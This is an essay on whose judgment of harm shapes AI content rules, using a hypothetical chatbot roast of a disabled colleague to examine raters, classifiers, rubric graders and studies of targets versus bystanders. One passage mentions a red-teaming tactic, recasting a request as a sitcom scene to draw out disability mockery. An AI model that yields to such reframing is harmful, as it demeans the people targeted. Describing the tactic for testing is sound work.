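# Victims' and bystanders' judgments of harm in AI content policy

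## Who judges harm when AI content rules are made

AI content policy is the set of rules about what an AI system may write, draw or help someone do. The companies that build chatbots and image generators write most of these rules, and many are meant to prevent harm, such as a rule that a chatbot should not insult people for their religion. A policy writer, a paid worker who labels examples, an outside tester or another AI model may judge whether a particular piece of content breaks such a rule. The person whom the content is about hardly ever does, because a chatbot answers within seconds and that person is usually not in the conversation.

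Who judges harm matters because people with different relationships to the same content often rate it differently. Researchers can measure how their ratings differ, but measurement alone cannot settle whose rating should prevail.

An office worker might ask a chatbot to write a "roast", a speech of friendly insults, for the leaving party of a colleague named Colin, who uses a wheelchair. Two rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, bear on this request. The first forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, including disabled people. It covers insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes", and neither users nor developers can turn it off. The second forbids gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but a user can override it with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example of the second rule, a user asks for a roast and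 mentions being a short, balding computer science professor. The model should write the roast, and refusing counts as a violation.

Either rule could apply to Colin. A joke about his slow typing comes under the default, which the request overrides. A joke about his wheelchair comes under the ban if it demeans him, but the ban's wording does not settle whether it does. Unlike the professor, Colin has not asked to be the butt of the joke. OpenAI's own testers have found the two kinds of content hard to separate. In the system card (technical report) for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped. The company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the main changes announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and models' accounts of their own limits.

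### From a written rule to a reply

A policy affects a chatbot only after someone turns it into instructions, usually with the help of raters, who read examples and label them. A company might show raters a draft roast and ask whether it demeans Colin because of his disability. Each answer is a harm rating, either a yes or no or a point on a scale. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), for example, used a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The ratings can then influence the chatbot in several ways.

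One way raters' judgments of harm enter content rules is through a classifier, a model that scores each text for some property such as toxicity. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes how Google's Perspective API, a commercial classifier, was trained on the share of raters who found a text toxic. If three of ten did, the text's training score was 0.3. The score doesn't record who those raters were. If a developer blocked everything above 0.5, a wheelchair joke that scored 0.3 would pass, even if the three raters who objected were the only wheelchair users among the ten.

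Another method uses preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses raters judged better. For example, a rater chooses between two roasts of Colin, one with a wheelchair joke and one about his spreadsheets. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Harm may never be mentioned. A rater who picks the wheelchair joke may have found it harmless, or hurtful but very funny, and the record is the same in either case.

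Developers can also score responses against a rubric, a set of written criteria. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this to test models against the *Model Spec*. Staff, with help from models such as GPT-5, wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the document, and a brief rubric for each conversation. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, is given the *Model Spec*, the rubric, and the conversation with the tested model's reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median is the final score. Only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

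At the checking stage, people label sample replies as compliant or not. When a label differs from the rubric's verdict, staff look for a mistake in the rubric, in the grader's reading of it or in the human label. A human label can be mistaken because raters are reporting what a rule requires, not how they feel about the reply. A rubric for the roast might read "teases Colin without mentioning his disability", and a grader could apply that perfectly without any view on what Colin would mind. He might well find a speech that avoids mentioning his wheelchair more patronising than one that mentions it.

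Red teaming, which means deliberately testing an AI system for harmful output, depends on the same kind of judgment. A tester might present the roast as a sitcom scene to see whether the chatbot then mocks Colin's disability, but someone still has to decide whether the reply counts as a failure.

The model may refuse, write a roast that avoids the wheelchair, or write a roast that leaves nothing out. The written rules don't fully determine which. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully match the text: training can lag behind a revision, it can never cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere.

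### How much of the judging models do

Models applying written principles now do a good deal of work that human raters would once have done. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and behavior it wants from them. Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which have the same form as the preference data collected from raters.

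OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow written policies as they think through a reply. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of replies and actions that the company's safety policies do not disallow. A companion measure covers refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI adds that its policies and graders change over time, so scores in different system cards are generally not comparable. A model's safety score can therefore improve because the model changed or because the definition of a safe reply did. Google (2026) also says it trains its models to fit its content safety policies and adds filters around the models. The development-stage safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations and include no human evaluation or red teaming.

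AI developers still use human raters. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its training materials. Both kinds of judge are therefore in use in 2026, though these statements don't show how much weight each carries.

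When a model does the rating, people still judge harm, but much of that judgment happens earlier, when they draft the principle, choose the examples and approve the rubric. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose changes to the *Model Spec*, dozens of people have written parts of it, and public feedback has prompted many revisions. A drafter who decides that a certain kind of joke demeans disabled people is reporting a personal reaction, guessing at someone else's, or drawing on experience. Which of these it is affects how much anyone should trust the rule.

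### Six positions

People can judge the roast from at least six positions.

| Position | Who holds it in Colin's case | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Actual target | Colin | Hearing these jokes from these colleagues |
| Past target of similar content | Someone whose co-workers once made a party joke of their disability | Memory of a comparable event |
| Member of the targeted group | Another wheelchair user, whom nobody has roasted | Life as a wheelchair user |
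| Imagined target | A rater who supposes, on instruction, that the roast is about them | Imagination |
| Predictor of the target's reaction | A rater who estimates how Colin would take it | A guess about Colin |
| Bystander | A guest at the party, or a crowd worker who reads the speech on a screen | The onlooker's own reaction |

Researchers have to recruit actual targets, past targets and group members, but imagining and predicting are tasks they can give anyone, so one rater can hold both kinds of position. A wheelchair user who reads Colin's roast for a rating company and reports a personal reaction is an in-group rater, because the speech touches a group the rater belongs to, and also a bystander, because the speech is about someone else. That person's position changes if the instruction is to "suppose this is about you". An out-group rater given the same instruction has to imagine the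 wheelchair as well as the party.

A phrase like "the victim's perspective" can blur the differences between the positions near the top of the table. Kim and colleagues (2021), in work on cyberbullying that Bhandari summarises, distinguished between them. They argued that the original victim could supply more context about a post than people who had been bullied at some time, and certainly more than outsiders who never had. Unlike another wheelchair user, Colin knows whether the colleague with the microphone has been kind to him for ten years.

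The office worker who typed the request is also predicting Colin's reaction. The worker has decided that Colin will laugh and may be well informed, but developers cannot check that. Some social media platforms remove certain posts only when the target reports them, but a chatbot has to act before Colin has heard anything, so any substitute for his judgment has to come from one of the other positions.

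### What the rater has to answer

Raters also answer different questions, which researchers often fail to keep separate: whether the roast hurts, whether it is acceptable, whether it breaks the rule, and whether the chatbot should refuse to write it or a platform should take it down. Colin could find the roast funny and still think that a chatbot should not write wheelchair jokes for anyone who asks. He could also be hurt and blame only his colleagues. A reviewer could find that the speech breaks the rule and think the rule is silly. Nobody is better placed than Colin to say whether he was hurt, but someone who has studied the guidelines may know better than he does whether the text violates them.

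In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two ways of asking raters for judgments. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and disagreement counts as information about what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view set out in written guidelines, and disagreement counts as a sign that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know what people think of wheelchair jokes, while prescriptive annotation suits a company that wants its policy applied consistently.

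To show how much this choice matters, the researchers split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked all the annotators to imagine coming across each post on social media, so everyone judged as a bystander. The groups differed only in the question and guidance they received.

| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
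| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same criteria question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Röttger and colleagues had picked posts on which earlier annotators split two to one, so these figures describe hard cases. In the third row, raters who were asked about criteria but given only a short definition agreed no more than raters giving personal opinions, probably because they were giving personal opinions too. This matters when a company says that its raters applied a policy. The high agreement in the second row shows that people can follow detailed guidelines, but not that the guidelines draw the line where the targets of the posts would.

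If the question alone can move ratings this much, a study that changes the question and the position together is unreadable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 wheelchair users say the roast would hurt them, while 30 of 100 non-disabled raters say the chatbot should refuse to write it. It is tempting to report that wheelchair users see twice as much harm. But write *x* for the number of wheelchair users who would have said "refuse". The gap of 30 is then the sum of two parts:

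60 − 30 = (60 − *x*) + (*x* − 30)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the question, and the second is the effect of changing the rater. Nobody measured *x*. If *x* is 30, the two groups agree about refusing. If it is 60, the whole gap comes from the change of rater. If it is 20, wheelchair users are the *less* restrictive group, the opposite of the headline claim. Distinguishing these cases requires asking both groups the same question.

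Munir and colleagues did keep the wording of the harm question constant. Their 104 annotators rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender on the same five-point harm scale, but some first had a short conversation with an AI interviewer about their own experience of the subject. Those annotators gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 against 2.78 for the others. The question's wording cannot explain that difference, although the team acknowledges that annotators may have sensed what the researchers hoped to see.

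How raters are asked to judge also affects who should be recruited, though researchers disagree about whom to choose. Bhandari advises seeking out people with an insider's perspective for descriptive work, but accepts outsiders where a precise codebook leaves little to personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied pool of raters even for prescriptive work, because every set of guidelines has gaps that raters fill from their own views. They also warn that whoever chooses the single view that the guidelines express may overlook marginalised people. Munir and colleagues go further and argue that quick rule-following favours the reading of someone "with no stake in the content".

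Colin's roast suggests that the answer depends on the joke. Almost any rater whose codebook bans disability slurs will catch one. The line "Colin never once stood up for us in a meeting" contains no slur, and one rater may hear a harmless pun while another hears a joke they have been told many times before.

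## Ratings by observers and by people who imagine being the target

A company that cannot ask the target of a roast how he feels about it can still ask its raters to imagine being him. Hardly any research has tested whether this makes raters judge online content more strictly, and the evidence from nearby fields is mixed. Raters might be stricter because people presumably mind an insult more when it is about them.

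### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The test itself would be simple. Researchers take one piece of content, such as a fake nude image, and a large group of raters. A coin toss decides whether each rater reads "someone made this of you" or "someone made this of another person". Everyone then answers the same question on the same scale, for instance "How much does this harm the person it shows, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely)?" Because chance sorted the raters, the two groups should be alike in age, gender and past experience, and the difference between their averages is the effect of the position:

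effect of position = average rating for "you" − average rating for "another person"

A positive result would mean that imagined targets see more harm than bystanders do.

The researchers should describe the other person as someone who resembles the rater. A woman who imagines a fake nude of herself pictures a woman, but a woman who reads about "another person" may picture a man or a film star, and bystanders' ratings depend on whom they have in mind. Raters who read about another person may also imagine themselves in the picture without being told to, which would shrink the difference between the groups, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how much they did this.

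As of December 2026, no published study of AI-generated content appears to have randomly assigned participants to the position of target or bystander and compared their ratings of harm. In some studies, all participants took the target's position, and in others, all took the bystander's. One experiment on cyberbullying did assign the two positions at random, but its participants rated the fairness of a moderation decision instead of the harm.

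### Judging a fake video of oneself

*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people judge AI content when they imagine being its target. It surveyed 315 US adults through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each respondent read three short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 18, in which somebody uses generative AI to make a video of the respondent without their knowledge. The scenarios differ in who makes the video (an intimate partner or a stranger), what it shows the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and why the person makes it (to harm the respondent, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure).

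Respondents rated how acceptable it was to make the video, share it privately, post it publicly, pass it on after receiving it, and search for it. They rated each action separately on a five-point scale from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable".

Across the scenarios in Brigham and colleagues' study, the median share of respondents who called making the video somewhat or totally unacceptable was about 90%. The median was about 94% for the three kinds of sharing, but only 53% for searching.

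When a partner made a video for entertainment, only 32% of the imagined targets objected to a sports video and 45% to one that made them say something. Of the sexual videos, the one a partner made for the partner's own pleasure drew the mildest reaction, and 82% still objected to it. The odds of a more favourable rating for making a video were about 19 times as high when the maker wanted to entertain as when the maker wanted to do harm.

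People who imagined being the target gave very different written explanations. One respondent called a fake sexual video "a violation of my body", but a few said they would feel flattered if a partner made one. Some trusted a partner more than a stranger, while others thought a partner who did this had betrayed them. Partners got more favourable ratings than strangers only when they meant no harm.

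These answers are about acceptability, which people can judge without thinking about how they would feel. The most common reason respondents gave for calling a video unacceptable was that they had not consented. Respondents also rated the making of real intimate images within a relationship, with consent. Of 154 people who had judged a partner's fake sexual video, 116 found the real, consensual kind totally acceptable, and none found the fake totally acceptable. They evidently did not object to intimate images in general. In the scenario, respondents are also unaware of the video and so have no reason to be distressed yet, which means their answers cannot simply be forecasts of distress.

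Asking people to imagine themselves as targets is risky for people who have already been targets. Brigham and colleagues consulted experts trained in clinical psychology and sexual trauma. The consent form warned that the scenarios would describe synthetic media of the respondent, and the survey asked for consent again after explaining generative AI. Respondents could decline any question about intimate images, and at the end they received contact details for support organisations. The researchers also gave support resources to the team members who read the written answers. The survey had three scenarios and took about 15 minutes. A company that asked raters to imagine themselves as the target of every item they rated during a working day would be asking far more of them.

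Because every scenario was about "you", the survey cannot show whether respondents would have been milder or harsher about a video of somebody else.

### What bystanders' ratings respond to

*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, a survey of bystanders by Eaton, Scott and colleagues, showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one nude image each. The researchers had commissioned the images, which showed no real person. They asked participants to suppose that someone had taken a clothed photo from a social media page, "undressed" it with an app, and shared the result on the same platform.

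The six images showed one Black, one East Asian and one white person of each gender. The three women had the same body, as did the three men, and differed only in face and skin tone. If participants saw more harm in one image than in another, it was probably because of the person shown.

The harm score averaged participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of three statements: that creating the image "could seriously hurt the person pictured", that the person might feel sexually violated, and that the person might benefit (reverse-scored). Participants also rated a parallel set of statements about sharing the image. Because the statements concern effects on the person pictured, the score is closer to a prediction of harm to the target than to a report of the rater's own disgust. Answers to the three statements were only moderately consistent with one another.

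| Who was in the image, or who was rating | Average perceived harm from creating it (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Female target / male target | 4.17 / 4.04 |
| Female rater / male rater | 4.23 / 3.98 |
| Raters in Australia / UK / US | 4.19 / 4.17 / 3.96 |
| White / East Asian / Black woman, judged by US raters | 4.11 / 4.05 / 3.78 |

Every average is close to 4, so bystanders as a whole took the harm seriously, and most of the differences are small. The gap between male and female raters is about twice the gap between male and female targets. Male and female raters also differ when they imagine being the target. In the survey by Brigham and colleagues, men's odds of rating the making of a video more favourably were about 2.5 times those of other respondents. A company could therefore shift its harm ratings by changing the proportion of men among its raters, even if its instructions stayed the same.

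The most troubling result is that US raters thought the same act did less harm to a Black woman than to a white or East Asian woman. Eaton and colleagues had predicted this before collecting the data, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. The overall pattern of significant results also held when they adjusted for how old, attractive and realistic the person looked. But the difference appeared only for creating the image, not for sharing it, and they found nothing comparable for male targets or among British and Australian raters. The researchers suspect that some participants guessed the study was about race and answered more carefully, especially outside the US. About 80% of the participants were white, so the study provides little evidence about how Black raters would have judged the same images.

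Fame seems to lower sympathy too. In *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, Fido, Rao and Harper gave 290 people in the UK a story about Taylor, who is attracted to Ashley but cannot start a relationship. Taylor makes videos with Ashley's face on a pornographic performer's body and shares them with friends. Depending on the version, Ashley is a local barista or a celebrity known for acting and singing, and either a man or a woman. Participants used seven-point scales to rate, for instance, whether Taylor's actions would frighten Ashley, whether the police should step in, and how much Ashley was to blame.

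In this study and a second one with 364 people, participants judged deepfakes of celebrities and of men more leniently. Fido and colleagues suggest that the public may see abuse as part of being famous, or may feel too distant from celebrities to empathise. They didn't ask any celebrities, so the leniency could be indifference, or an accurate guess that celebrities are better able to cope and to take legal action. Participants also said how likely they would be to make such a video if they could not get caught. In the first study, those who gave higher figures tended to see less harm to Ashley, though the correlation was modest (−0.28), so some bystanders may be judging from the perpetrator's point of view.

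In the second study, participants were more lenient when the maker kept the video for private use than when the maker shared it. Brigham and colleagues' participants, who imagined being the target, also thought sharing was worse than making. Both groups ranked the two acts in the same order, but we can't compare how severely they judged them, because one group rated acceptability and the other judged blame, criminality and harm.

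The setting matters to bystanders as well. In *Context and the Perception of Harm*, Foresta, Tonei and Vecchi (2026) asked 602 UK adults to judge four short scenarios of sexual harassment and a neutral one to disguise the theme. In each harassment scenario, a stranger harasses a man, a woman or a non-binary person, either in the street or through a direct message on social media. The harassment consists of explicit comments or something visual. Participants rated how serious the situation was from 1 to 7, and how likely they would be to report it to someone in authority.

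On average, participants rated online harassment 0.39 points less serious than harassment in the street, and their willingness to report it was 0.67 points lower. They also preferred lighter penalties for online incidents. The share choosing prison was about 12 percentage points lower, and the share choosing a verbal warning was about 15 points higher. They did not blame the target more for online harassment. Foresta and colleagues call this gap an "online discount" and describe the conduct as identical in both settings.

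That description fits only half of the scenarios. The explicit comments are much the same in the street and in a message. But the visual incident in the street is a stranger exposing himself or herself, while the online version is an explicit picture from an anonymous user. The researchers acknowledge that an exact match is impossible. Their estimates differ sharply between the two types:

| Type of harassment | Change in seriousness when online | Change in willingness to report when online |
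|---|---|---|
| Explicit comments | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Exposure in the street, explicit picture online | −0.68 | −1.29 |

The discount almost disappears when the online and offline conduct is nearly identical. Where it is large, participants may have thought that a stranger undressing a few metres away is more dangerous than a photograph. Foresta and colleagues prefer the explanation that people have learned to regard online harm as less serious. As support, they report that the discount was no smaller among people who had experienced online harassment or knew someone who had. It was larger among men. Both explanations could be partly right, but the experiment is weak evidence that people dismiss harmful *words* because they appear on a screen, and chatbots mostly produce words.

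Kugler and Pace, whose work Brigham and colleagues summarise, found that labelling a deepfake as fake reduced the harm that people saw in non-sexual videos but not in sexual ones. A rule that relies on labels may therefore satisfy bystanders only when the video is non-sexual.

A bystander's rating depends on the target's gender, race and fame, and on who the bystander is, which complicates comparisons between people who imagine being the target and "neutral" observers. If raters imagining themselves in a deepfake gave it a 4.5 and raters judging a deepfake of a pop star gave it a 4.0, the half-point difference could be due entirely to the choice of a pop star as the target.

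### Experiments that changed the position

The experiment closest to the ideal design was about cyberbullying. Van Laer (2014) describes it in *Social media users won't fight cyberbullying until they imagine what it's like*. In the story it used, a bully posts hundreds of messages depicting the reader as a "talentless, sex-crazed swindler", sets up a fake profile in the reader's name and provokes daily death threats against them. Van Laer reports that people who imagined themselves in this story accepted the policing of their conversations, while people who only read it, or who read dull facts, did not.

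The experiment behind that summary was more complicated. In it, 233 graduate business students read one of four versions of a notice from a social network's operator. Half of the students read about abuse of "you" and half about abuse of other people. Within each half, some read the story and some read a dry list of the same kinds of abuse. The operator then announced that it would delete abusive messages from the student's own page and close the profile of any student who behaved badly. Students rated the operator's explanation on seven-point scales, including how reasonable it was and how candid the operator had been.

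Students told to imagine being the target rated the explanation 0.69 points higher than those who read about a fellow student when the text was a story, but 0.90 points lower when it was a list. The popular summary leaves out the students who read the list and imagined being the target, whose ratings don't fit its simple message.

One proposed explanation is that readers absorbed in a story feel for its main character, whereas people who relate a list of facts to themselves examine the argument and find fault with it. Raters usually see a short item and a short instruction, which are more like a list of facts than a story. If the explanation is right, rating companies that add "imagine this is you" might make raters more critical of the rule instead of more sympathetic to the target.

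The outcome limits what anyone can conclude about harm, however, because a student could think the abuse terrible and the operator's explanation poor. The operator was also protecting the students as possible targets while threatening them as possible offenders. The instruction to imagine being the target worked only partially. On a seven-point measure of how much they had related the text to themselves, students given that instruction averaged 4.48 and the others 3.77. Many readers evidently put themselves in the target's place without prompting, and the same would probably happen in the missing experiment.

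Researchers have also changed how people think about an injury in a legal setting, where the rating is a sum of money. US jurors get very little guidance on how to set damages for pain and suffering. McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer, in *Framing the Jury* (1995), distinguished two ways to put the question to them. Jurors can be asked how much money a person would need to be "made whole" after an injury, or what "selling price" the person would have demanded beforehand to accept it.

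*Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (Avraham, 2006) reports that mock jurors' awards roughly doubled when they thought of themselves as the plaintiff, an appeal that US courts have mostly refused to let lawyers make. The doubling can't be attributed to the change of position alone, so it is limited evidence that imagined targets see more harm. McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer distinguish two questions that a juror can ask in the injured person's place, one after the injury ("what would make up for this?") and one before it ("what would you have had to pay me to agree to it?"). The second question lets the imagined target refuse, and people tend to demand more for giving something up than they would accept as compensation for having lost it.

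The difference in timing itself matters for AI content. A chatbot has to act before the roast, so the natural question for an imagined target is whether he or she would agree to it. A platform reviewing a video of the party afterward would more naturally ask how bad the roast was. If the jury result carries over, even the same raters will judge the same jokes more strictly when asked the first question.

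### Surveys that choose a position through their wording

In many surveys of online harm, a pronoun determines whether respondents answer as targets or observers, and the researchers never mention this choice. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu (2023), in *Online Harassment*, asked 340 US adults to rate 11 kinds of harassment. Every item described harassment of the respondent, such as "Shared sexually explicit photos of you on social media". The ratings therefore come from people imagining themselves as targets, or from actual targets if they were remembering a real event.

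Respondents rated physical, sexual and psychological harm separately, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Sharing sexual photos scored 6.31 for psychological harm, and doxxing, which here meant posting someone's home address along with a threat, scored 6.29. When Schoenebeck and colleagues averaged the three kinds of harm, photo sharing scored highest, at 4.87, and insults scored lowest, at 2.4. The average for insults understates the psychological harm people see in them, because few people think that an insult causes bodily or sexual injury. In a follow-up survey of 615 people, respondents saw more psychological and sexual harm in repeated harassment than in a single incident, but no more harm in harassment by a group than by one person.

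The same lead researcher later put similar questions to nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries, again asking about things done to "you". According to the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), the respondent's country explained the most variation in the answers, followed by gender. People everywhere agreed that sharing sexual photos without consent was the worst, but respondents in India, Colombia, Pakistan and China thought insults were more damaging to personal safety and family reputation than US respondents did. One of the researchers, Amna Batool, pointed out that damage to a woman's reputation can lead to divorce, house arrest or even murder.

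Raters who follow the instruction to "imagine it is you" imagine the content reaching them in their own circumstances. A rater in Michigan who imagines receiving an insult meant for a woman in Lahore may expect to be upset for an afternoon. A bystander who knows something about the woman's life and considers how the insult would affect her could well rate it as more harmful.

Other studies let participants choose whose perspective to take. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people, including 40 experts, most of whom worked in content moderation and policy. Each participant sorted 20 cards, with labels such as "Hate Speech" and "Animal Abuse", from most to least severe, without being told whose harm to consider. Participants often switched between the target's perspective and the viewer's as they sorted, and the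 harm they attributed to viewers was mostly the distress of seeing something terrible. One participant instead imagined the worst thing happening to a loved one.

Thinking about themselves sometimes led participants to see a harm as less severe. One ranked the non-consensual sharing of sexual images fairly low because, he said, he would have chosen to trust the wrong person with his pictures. Participants also argued about parents who post bath-time photos of their children. One gave weight to the parents' innocent intentions, and another to what strangers might do with the pictures. These participants were thinking about different people, as well as disagreeing about severity. A ranking that averages their answers mixes several points of view in unknown proportions. Scheuerman and colleagues also drew many of their participants from the profession that writes content rules.

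### Why imagined targets might see less harm

Psychologists and media researchers have two older findings that count against the idea that people always rate harm to themselves as worse. One is the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983. People tend to believe that media influence others more than themselves. A typical study asks how much a violent film or a political advertisement would affect "you" and how much it would affect other people, then subtracts:

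third-person gap = perceived effect on others − perceived effect on oneself

People usually think others are more influenced than they are themselves, particularly when the influence would be embarrassing to admit. They like to think of themselves as hard to fool, and they know their own doubts about an advertisement better than anyone else's.

The finding concerns the audience for a piece of content, not its target. Someone may believe that jokes about wheelchair users make other guests at the party more callous without considering Colin. So the effect applies most directly to rules that protect readers, such as rules against propaganda. It may also extend to targets if people are as confident of their resilience as they are of their judgment. Raters would then expect a roast to hurt them less than it would hurt someone else, and the effect of position would be negative. This extension is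 a guess that still needs to be tested by experiment.

The other finding comes from a 2014 experiment with real pain. Molly Crockett and colleagues had participants choose between a larger sum of money with more electric shocks and a smaller sum with fewer. The participant always kept the money, but the shocks went to the participant in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

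The researchers described each person's choices with a simple model. Suppose that one option offers Δ*m* more money than the other and also Δ*s* more shocks. Its extra value to the chooser is

*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*

where *κ* (kappa), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the chooser dislikes causing or suffering the shocks. At 0 only money counts, and at 1 only shocks do. The chooser is indifferent when *V* is zero, which happens when the extra money per extra shock equals *κ*/(1 − *κ*). To take invented values, a person with a *κ* of 0.2 for their own pain would accept a shock for 0.25 units of money. If the same person's *κ* for a stranger's pain were 0.3, the price would rise to about 0.43. Most participants showed a difference in this direction.

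This contradicts any general rule that harm to oneself counts for more, but raters differ from Crockett's participants. The participants were causing the pain and making money from it, so they may have been avoiding guilt as much as weighing pain. A rater who labels a roast has not caused any harm. In Colin's case, the office worker who asks for the speech most resembles those participants. That person stands to get the laughs, and may hesitate over a joke about Colin that they would readily include in a speech about themselves.

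The type of content probably matters too. People who imagine a sexual deepfake of themselves may find it hard to feel detached, since many of Brigham and colleagues' respondents objected even to one made by a partner. Insults are different, because many people take pride in laughing them off. Raters who imagine being Colin may decide that they would take the wheelchair joke well and approve it, even though they would have winced if they had watched him hear it.

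## How well imagining predicts what targets feel

A rater who imagines being Colin is making a prediction, and the prediction can be wrong whether the rater expects to laugh at the wheelchair joke or to wince at it. Psychologists call this affective forecasting: saying how one would feel in a situation one is not in. To test it, they ask some people how they would feel if an event happened, ask people who have lived through the event how they do feel, and compare the averages:

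forecasting error = average predicted feeling − average reported feeling

If the feeling is distress, a positive error means that people expected to suffer more than they did. Researchers have often found that people overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, a pattern they call the impact bias. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* gives two examples, the nerves people expect when running a race and the gloom they expect if their presidential candidate loses. It also describes this rule as too simple, because some studies have found accurate forecasts and others have found underestimates.

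*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes two main causes of the bias. One is focalism, or concentrating on the central event and forgetting whatever else will be going on. The other is immune neglect, or underestimating one's ability to adapt. People who imagine a serious illness, for example, think of the fear and suffering and overlook treatment, friends and a career they enjoy. A rater who imagines being Colin may likewise picture the wheelchair joke and forget the other nine minutes of the speech. Memory may make this worse. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, extreme examples of an event come to mind most easily, so a rater may be thinking of the cruellest roast they have ever sat through.

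All of this would push imagined ratings of harm up, while pride in one's own toughness would push them down.

### Imagining a racist remark and hearing one

The best-known test involving prejudice is reported in *Mispredicting affective and behavioral responses to racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009). *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 120 volunteers, none of them Black. Half of them sat, one at a time, in a room with two actors, one Black and one white, posing as fellow participants. The Black actor left to use a phone and bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then either said nothing, made a disparaging remark about Black people, or used a racist slur. When the Black actor came back, everyone filled in a survey about their mood, and the volunteer chose one actor as a partner for a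 word task. The other half of the volunteers only heard about these events and predicted how they would feel and whom they would choose.

The people who imagined the scene expected either remark to upset them a great deal, but those who heard the remarks reported no more distress than those who had heard nothing. Between 10 and 20% of the forecasters said they would choose the white actor, but 63% of the people in the room did. Kawakami's team then tried to help the forecasters by showing them a video filmed from the volunteer's seat, but it made little difference. Of those who watched it, 17% predicted that they would pick the white actor, while 73% of the people who lived through the scene did.

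Forecasters may have given the answer they thought respectable, but Yong points out that the people in the room were also answering in front of researchers and had the same reason to look good. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. However, *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019) reviewed research on both witnesses and targets and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. Two of the three reviewers had worked on the original experiment.

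For content policy, the experiment is evidence only about bystanders. The volunteers witnessed a remark about someone else, who was out of the room. Their calm shows that bystanders are bad at predicting how bystanders will react, but not how the Black actor would have felt if the scene had been real and he had overheard.

Witnesses who belong to the target's group may also react differently from these volunteers. Gallegos, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Bearing witness to police brutality affects psychological and cardiovascular responses*, showed Black and white Americans images of police violence. The images changed Black participants' heartbeats in a way that indicates less activity in the body's calming system, and made them worry more about becoming victims themselves. White participants showed neither change.

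### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) makes the main criticism of research on the impact bias, which is that forecasters and experiencers often answer different questions without noticing. A forecaster who has just imagined an event and is asked "How will you feel?" takes this to mean "How will you feel about it?" Someone who has lived through the event is asked "How are you feeling?" days later, with no mention of the event, and may be thinking about something else.

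In one study, US students predicted three weeks before the 2008 presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. In the days after he won, some reported how happy they were in general, and others how happy they were about the result. Students had overestimated the strength of their general feelings but had predicted their feelings about the result quite accurately.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The table gives the average gap between predicted and reported feelings in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

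| What people reported afterwards, and when | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Only the first figure differed reliably from zero. Both experiments on racist remarks fall into that class, with overestimates of 2.15 and 0.78. The people in the room may therefore have seemed more indifferent than they were, because the mood survey never mentioned the remark. This omission can't explain the choice of partner, however, since the volunteers chose between two people and did not rate a mood.

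Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Their corrections raise the last figure in the table from about zero to 0.50. The two sides never agreed on how to classify the studies, and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* still describes the status of the bias as debated. But people forecast their feelings about an event better than their general mood some time later, even by the critics' figures.

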